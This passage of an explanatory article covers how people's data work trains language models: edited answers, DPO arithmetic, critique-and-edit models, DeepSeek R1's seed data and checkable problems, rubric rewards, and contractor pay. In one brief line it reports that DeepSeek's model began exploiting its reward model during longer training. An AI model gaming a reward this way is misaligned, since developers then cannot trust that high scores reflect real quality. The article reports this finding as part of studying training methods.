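| Reasoning and tools | 1.6 | 47 | 130 |
| All | 3.8 | 45 | 284 |

Answers were about a fifth longer than Llama 2's, so an editor had more text to check. Meta reports only that "a portion" of the comparisons included an edited answer, so it is unclear how much of the work was editing.

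When Meta trained Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, one reply could take several messages, for example a search request followed by reasoning about the results. Annotators judged each message separately. They chose between two candidates or, if both had major problems, edited one. The model then continued from the chosen or edited message, so editing kept it from building on a flawed one.

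Editing lets annotators reach the later steps of a task. Suppose a task takes five messages, and the annotator sees two candidates for each message, each with a 60% chance of being sound. Both candidates fail 16% of the time, so an annotator who could only choose between them would have a sound message at every step in about 42% of tasks. An annotator who can also repair a message can finish every task, so the developer gets judgments about steps that the model would rarely have reached alone. To reduce the number of repairs, Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of tool use.

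Scialom called the method "teacher critic" when he described it on Latent Space. He said RLHF generally gave better results for programming than SFT on code written by people, contrary to the usual intuition that SFT suits programming because a program is either correct or not. This was partly because RLHF costs less and is easier to scale, and partly because people make mistakes when they write code. Editing was a compromise. When the model's two programs were both very bad, correcting the better one gave the developer a demonstration exactly where the model had failed.

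Scialom said this helps a model get out of its "local minimum". In optimisation, a local minimum is a point where every small change makes the result worse, although a better solution exists further away. He used the term loosely for a model whose answers to some prompt are all bad. His account covers only the worst cases, whereas *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes editing as a general way to improve the preferred answer.

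### One corrected sentence as training data

In the Eiffel Tower draft, the annotator replaces the false sentence with another of 20 words: "The city had planned to take it down after twenty years, but spared it because it was useful for radio." The other 180 words stay as they were. At Llama 2's ratio of tokens to words, the answer has about 267 tokens, of which about 27 are new. The developer now has four training records:

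| Record | Method that can use it |
|---|---|
| Corrected draft as a demonstration | SFT |
| Corrected draft preferred to first draft | Reward model or DPO |
| First draft preferred to second draft | Reward model or DPO |
| Corrected draft preferred to second draft | Reward model or DPO |

An edited answer is a demonstration close to what the model would write anyway, which reduces the risk of damaging its other abilities. Suppose the answer has 240 unchanged tokens and 27 new ones, and the model gives each unchanged token a probability of 0.5 and each new one 0.1. The unchanged tokens add 166 to the SFT loss and the new ones add 62, so the correction is a tenth of the text but accounts for 27% of the loss. Training on the unchanged tokens mostly reinforces wording the model already used, including any faults the annotator missed.

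Under the same assumption, the new tokens carry about 90 bits, while a choice between two drafts carries at most one. The useful information is in the changes. Ranking the corrected draft above the original adds almost nothing, because the annotator was supposed to improve it.

The shared wording helps a reward model pick out the sentence that changed. But if edited answers always win, the model may instead learn to recognise signs of human editing, such as a change of style mid-paragraph, and reward those.

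In DPO, most of an edited pair cancels out. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\text{answer}) = \log p(\text{start}) + \log p(\text{sentence} \mid \text{start}) + \log p(\text{rest} \mid \text{start}, \text{sentence})$$

Both versions begin with the same words, so the first term is equal for both and disappears from the difference Δ on which the DPO loss depends. If the text after the correction is about equally probable in both versions, this leaves

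$$\Delta \approx \log \frac{p(\text{new sentence})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{new sentence})} - \log \frac{p(\text{old sentence})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{old sentence})}$$

If training makes the new sentence ten times as probable and the old one one-tenth as probable, Δ rises from 0 to 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

As with whole answers, the loss can also fall without the new sentence becoming any more probable, and the model might then write some third sentence that nobody has checked. For Llama 3, Meta guarded against this kind of drift by adding a fifth of the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

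$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2 \, L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{chosen})$$

Meta had another problem with tokens that appear in both answers. Llama 3 sometimes repeated the end of its answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected this happened because DPO was pushing the probability of the same formatting markers up and down at once, so it left those markers out of the loss. The two answers in an edited pair share nearly all their words, so the text after the correction could suffer from a similar conflict, though Meta doesn't report whether it did.

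### Describing the fault instead of fixing it

Meta's annotators could also leave the rewriting to the model, an approach that an earlier experiment tested separately. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired experienced annotators to produce training data from 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one annotator chose between two model summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote their own ideal summary.

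A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions then wrote five revisions of the faulty summary in response to the criticism, and the same model picked the one that seemed to address it best. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on these revisions and another on the annotators' own summaries. Judges compared the results on 698 test posts with new summaries by human writers:

| Training data (5,000 examples) | Preferred to human summary, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
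|---|---|---|
| Model's original summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Revisions based on criticism | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Revisions, then best-of-64 with a reward model | – | 50.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under two percentage points, so the revisions were about as useful for training as the annotators' summaries, not clearly better. That is still notable, because judges preferred those summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. Using both kinds of feedback gave the largest gain. Best-of-64 without fine-tuning on revisions reached 45.1% in the second evaluation.

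The revisions were also closer to GPT-3's own wording, with an average loss of 1.37 under the original model, compared with 1.61 for the annotators' summaries. Scheurer and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning on the revisions to change the model less than fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries, but it changed the model more when they measured the difference on text written without a prompt. That result may not apply to summaries, but it is a reason not to assume that training on lightly revised text always keeps a model close to the original.

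When the model does the rewriting, it may not act on the criticism. The selected revisions addressed the most important fault 57% of the time, compared with 31% for revisions made without criticism and 74% for summaries that annotators wrote from scratch. Small models were much worse at following corrections. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so they probably ignore criticism less often now.

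The wording of the feedback matters too. In the group's 2022 test, 100 pieces of feedback were enough for a model to match human-written summaries. In 2023, a model trained on 100 examples did worse than the instruction-following model that wrote the first drafts. The researchers wrote the 2022 feedback themselves and often described what the summary should include, while the feedback from paid annotators in 2023 was more varied. The human summaries in the 2023 comparison were also better.

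The method gave a larger gain in programming. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) applied it to a 6.1-billion-parameter model and a set of basic Python problems. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose by 10 percentage points, whereas training a copy on the solutions supplied with the problems lowered that share by about four points. Criticism written by a model worked far less well than criticism written by people, and the model that made the corrections did poorly when one comment described several bugs.

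### Teaching a model to edit

Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project collected criticism and edits from different people. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words about an answer, beginning with a verdict that ranged from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most. Other annotators edited the answer to address those criticisms and summarised their changes. The project recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries, and its training data contained 14,461 edited answers.

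Most kinds of answer stayed about the same length after editing. General answers, originally about 1,700 characters long, grew by an average of 34 characters. Programs grew by 782 characters, about a third, probably because editors added comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases. Individual edits varied widely and could add or remove many hundreds of characters.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write criticism and another to revise an answer in response to it, rather than training an assistant directly on these edits. Both models started from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the criticism described clear faults. The researchers suspect that it had learned to copy the draft because human edits keep most of the original tokens, so copying gives a low loss on most of the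 text.

They fixed this by training a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or an unchanged copy. They then used that reward model to train the editing model with reinforcement learning, and it stopped copying. Edits can need rankings too, because SFT on edits gives too little weight to the few words that matter.

On Arena Hard, an automatic test with hard prompts, one round of criticism and editing raised Llama 3.3's score from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is close to the margin of error. When Nemotron criticised and edited its own answers, it scored 84.6. An editing model trained without the criticism scored 84.5, so specific criticism seems to matter on hard prompts. On a test with easier prompts, the editing model trained without criticism did better.

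The researchers raised Nemotron's score to 92.7 by generating many drafts and criticisms and keeping the best result, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16 alone. However, they also used a newer model to choose the winner for the higher score. In the test on 50 prompts mentioned earlier, which used this system, six prompts were excluded because they had an invalid pair. People preferred the edited answers for 16 of the remaining prompts and the unedited ones for 7, and rated the others about the same. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eleven, so the human evidence is weaker than the automatic scores.

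Finally, the system answered about 22,000 prompts, and the researchers used the answers as demonstrations. After training on them, Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8 without any editing at the time of use. Much of that gain may come from copying Nemotron, which had written the first drafts. Nemotron rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after the same training, which is a better guide to what the criticism and editing added. The 14,461 human edits could now be used to produce synthetic demonstrations, so their cost could be spread over any number of new answers. None of these tests shows whether an edit is worth more than a ranking that costs the same.

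### What an edit costs

Wang and colleagues give no price per edit. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their data and human evaluations together, or about $6.25 for each of the 6,398 posts they used for training and testing. Each post needed a comparison, a criticism and a written summary. This is several times what the speeds and pay assumed earlier suggest, but an unknown part of the money paid for the evaluations.

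At the same assumed speeds, the Eiffel Tower correction adds about 1.8 minutes to the ranking. In that time, the annotator rereads the better draft and writes 20 new words.

| Task with 200-word answers; annotator also writes the prompt | Time | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two drafts | 3.9 min | $0.97 |
| Compare two drafts and correct 20 words | 5.7 min | $1.43 |
| Write one answer | 11.2 min | $2.80 |

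Editing an answer takes about half as long as writing one, and the developer also gets the comparisons. But the estimate assumes the annotator already knows the sentence is false. If checking it takes five minutes, editing takes almost as long as writing an answer at the assumed speed, although a careful writer would also have to check facts.

Editing also loses its advantage when the draft is poor. If new words take 50% longer to write when they have to fit into someone else's text, editing a 200-word draft is quicker than starting afresh only if less than about 60% of it needs to change. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most annotators had rated "not helpful", because they needed complete rewriting, and "perfectly helpful" ones, because they had nothing to improve. Editing is therefore most worthwhile for drafts of middling quality, while the case Scialom described, where both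 answers are very bad, may call for a demonstration written from scratch.

### When editors change too little, or the wrong thing

Annotators who edit a draft tend to keep its plan, a habit that psychologists call anchoring. Someone correcting the Eiffel Tower answer would probably keep its order and emphasis, even if a better answer would have begun with the 1889 World's Fair. Annotators who write from scratch have no draft to anchor them. Editors who earn the same for a small correction as for a large one also have a financial reason to find little wrong.

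HelpSteer3 provides some evidence about how pay affects editing. Early in the project, many editors ignored the criticism and made the changes they thought were needed. When the researchers inspected these disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suggest that editors had a reason to overlook faults that would take a lot of work to fix, while critics had no such reason. For 3,274 answers that had both a bad edit and a later good one, the bad edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average and the good ones lengthened it by 33. This fits their explanation, since deleting takes less work than writing, but the figures can't separate the effect of pay from anchoring because both make editors avoid large changes.

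One of the project's answers was about "tourism marriage", meaning weddings held at a holiday destination. A critic had said that a bullet point about unique experiences was too generic to include. The good edit removed only that point. The bad edit also cut a point about the local economy and added a paragraph on couples who marry legally at home first. A reward model trained to prefer the bad edit to the original would have learned from changes the critic hadn't asked for.

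Requiring a minimum number of changed words would not reliably prevent lazy edits. An editor could meet the minimum in the Eiffel Tower draft by replacing "began" with "started" and "large" with "big", and leave the false sentence in place. The chosen answer would then be no better than the rejected one, and DPO would train the model to prefer one synonym to another. Nvidia's requirement that editors summarise their changes is harder to satisfy with such edits, because the researchers could have a model check each summary against the criticism.

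Users also edit an assistant's drafts, for example when they correct an email before sending it. Those edits cost the developer nothing and come from someone who knows what the email is for, but they are harder to interpret. A user who adds a colleague's name is supplying a fact the model couldn't have known, and training on that change could encourage it to invent names. A user in a hurry may send a draft they dislike, so an unchanged draft isn't always a good one. A paid editor working from written criticism costs more, but the developer knows why the editor made each change.

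## What are people still paid to write?

Developers train on more demonstrations than they did in 2022, though people seem to write fewer of them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, a million for Tülu 3 and more than 100,000 for DeepSeek's R1. Models also judge answers. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by another DeepSeek model.

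Some people are still paid to write long answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. She took a job through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model the work was for.

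### Seed examples for a new format

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and for using the required format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They argue that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn.

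R1-Zero still learned from human reasoning, because its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning then made the good ones more common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person and in the language of the question. It had R1-Zero answer thousands of problems several times each and kept the readable attempts with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more of it, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.

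The annotators were therefore editing. They supplied the tone and layout, and R1-Zero had already done the mathematics. DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this seed data before any reinforcement learning:

| Test | R1-Zero | Seed data only | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Hard chat prompts (Arena Hard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |
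| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

Training on a few thousand examples produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was weaker at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small dataset. Later training restored the AIME score, but the olympiad score stayed below R1-Zero's. The style of the examples was chosen mainly for commercial reasons, since users find it more engaging, and the researchers acknowledge that it may also lead people to trust the model more than they should.

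For tasks with no reliable automatic reward, such as creative writing, DeepSeek still used people to create supervised data. It limited reinforcement learning on these tasks to a few hundred steps because the model began to exploit the reward model if training went on longer.

A refusal policy also has to come from outside the model, because the developer decides what the model should refuse. Meta's annotators wrote a few thousand safety demonstrations for Llama 2 in 2023. For R1, DeepSeek set guidelines, then trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labelled safe or unsafe under those guidelines. The number of refusals people still write for commercial assistants isn't public.

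### Professional work as training material

Developers are also paying for written demonstrations again, at a much higher price. El Chmouri (2025) reported in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were working on an OpenAI project called Mercury. They earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel for transactions such as restructurings and stock market listings. Each was expected to submit one model a week and to follow the industry's formatting conventions, down to margin sizes and percentages in italics. A reviewer commented on each submission, and the contractor fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

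A financial model that took 404 minutes, the average for a GDPval task, would cost about $1,010 in pay, some 400 times the illustrative price of a chat answer. A hundred contractors would produce about 5,200 of these models a year for roughly $5 million. The same money would buy several million comparisons at their illustrative price.

The Bloomberg story, which relies on documents its reporters saw and an unnamed person familiar with the project, says the bankers were helping to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI said only that it works with experts, through outside suppliers, "to improve and evaluate" its models. The story doesn't establish how OpenAI uses the spreadsheets. A model could learn to reproduce them, or a grader could use them as reference answers when scoring the model's attempts.

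A second project seems to have a different purpose. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload work from current or past jobs. Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the actual file produced in response. OpenAI wanted tasks the contractors had really done, but also accepted realistic invented ones.

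A confidential OpenAI document quoted in the report says the tasks would let the company "measure how well AI models perform". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes the same project as serving both training and evaluation, but the quoted document is evidence only for evaluation. The files could be used for either, but training on the test tasks would make the developer's test results meaningless.

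Both projects collected finished files, which show an agent what to produce but very little about how. A workbook contains the formulas but not the order in which the banker entered them, the source documents they opened or the mistakes they undid. To demonstrate the process, a developer has to record a person at work, including what was on the screen before each click or keystroke. The developer can then apply the SFT loss to each action, as with each word of an answer. Neither account describes such recordings, so neither is evidence of how much developers spend on them.

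Work files carry a legal risk that chat answers don't. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information before uploading anything, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so. A lawyer quoted in the WIRED report said this left contractors to decide what was confidential. They could also break agreements with former employers even after removing names and figures.

### Problems, tests and environments

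Nobody has to write solutions for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DeepSeek used about 80,000 automatically checkable problems to train R1: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Each mathematics problem came with its final answer, and each programming problem came with tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether they are correct.

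For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 answers, and the training method compared them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an answer and *A* is how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer, or away from it if *A* is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, for simplicity, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero's training produced more than five million answers, far more than people could have marked.

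The remaining human work is writing problems of the right difficulty and reliable ways to check the answers. DeepSeek took most of its programming problems from competition websites, which keep their test cases private, so it had a model write programs that generated new tests. It then checked those tests against solutions people had submitted to the sites. It dropped any test that a correct submission failed and kept tests that caught incorrect submissions, which nobody had paid for as training data.

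Training an agent takes more than a question and an answer. The environment might be a copy of an online shop with a customer's complaint, the order records and a program that checks whether the right refund went through. Guo and colleagues noted that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, and expected the next version to fix this because such environments aren't hard to build. Lambert describes 2026 as the year of training agents over many steps. By December 2026, the job site AITraining.jobs listed environments for agents as a separate category of work, alongside writing.

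### Rubrics

Most professional work has no final answer that a program can match. A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions that a model can answer one at a time, and turns the answers into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic calculation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*, and *c* is 1 if a judge model finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake.

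One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, since correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional and one about a common mistake, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that applied the formula correctly but recommended all 780 milliequivalents at once might meet only one essential and one important criterion, and score 0.32. An answer that missed only the optional criterion would score 0.94. Reinforcement learning then uses this score in place of the right-or-wrong mark it uses for mathematics.

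Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, through SFT | 20.4% |
| A judge model's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
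| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. This worked better in the researchers' main experiments than adding up fixed weights, which they call brittle.

Imitating expert answers gave the worst result in the table, and learning from human-written rubrics raised the score by 14 points. But doctors' rubrics also decide the test score, so the test rewards what the rubrics taught. The comparison changes two things at once, because the SFT model copied text while the others practised on their own answers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the method. A separate test in science gives the method some support. Training on model-written rubrics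 raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which aren't graded with a rubric, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's overall mark.

The last two rows weaken the case for paying people to write whole rubrics. A model that had seen a good answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as people's, but its rubrics were less useful without the answer. A carefully written answer may be more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate, which would explain why Katya's project called for both.

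Models can also write bad criteria. One of the science prompts asks about "immulcifiers", which looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and made explaining how immulcifiers work an important criterion, so the trained model would be rewarded for explaining a substance that doesn't exist. An expert would probably have noticed the error. The researchers also found that criteria about common mistakes made no difference to the score, possibly because a model struggles to predict which mistakes matter.

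Rubrics are also useful for tasks whose answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, cites work that used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that still reached the correct answer. A reward based only on the final answer would have missed those steps.

### What specialists earn

The work pays far more than the $15 an hour assumed earlier, at least in advertisements. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150, while a video editor who wrote captions for clips and rated generated videos was on up to $45. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on the same company, collected these rates in 2026:

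| Work | Hourly rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Average on Mercor | $111 | Mercor's website |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of job sites |

Mercor's other claims suggest that this is mostly part-time work. It says it pays out more than $4 million a day and that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. At $111 an hour, that averages six to eight hours a week per person, depending on whether the daily figure includes weekends.

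A wider sample gives lower rates. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Rates also varied widely within a field. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

Workers don't always receive what the advertisements promise. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor then cancelled it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. According to Dagens PS, some people labelling data in Swedish reported earning as little as €3 an hour after a company advertised at least €26.

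High pay doesn't guarantee that people do the work themselves, either. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to write their criticism of a model's answers, which is one reason it makes contractors install time-tracking software.

An expensive rubric can cost little per answer because a developer can use it to grade many answers. At Mercor's claimed average hourly rate, a prompt and rubric that took three hours to write would cost $333. If training used the prompt ten times, with 16 answers each time, the developer would pay about $2 per answer for the expert's work, plus a little for the judge model. The developer could also use the same rubric on its next model. A comparison costs less, but it covers only the two answers the annotator read.

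### When is a person's writing still worth buying?

People are still paid to write mostly when the model can't yet produce a usable draft, or when they define what counts as a good answer and the model supplies the answers.

The bankers' spreadsheets fit the first condition best. When Bloomberg reported on them, professionals still had a narrow lead over the best model on GDPval. By OpenAI's own count, professionals have since lost that lead, so developers have less reason to buy ordinary professional work for models to imitate. The spreadsheets can still be useful under the second condition, as a standard for judging a model's attempts. Katya's lists of criteria, DeepSeek's problems and the doctors' rubrics also fit the second condition.

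People rewrote the model's drafts for R1's seed data even though they were already usable, because DeepSeek preferred a different style. People also still judge model outputs. On her next project, Katya rated chatbots' conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

Experts on Mercor often do both kinds of writing in one task. According to Dagens PS, they write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Such problems can quickly lose their value. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He has then given them to the latest ChatGPT and received the answer in half an hour.
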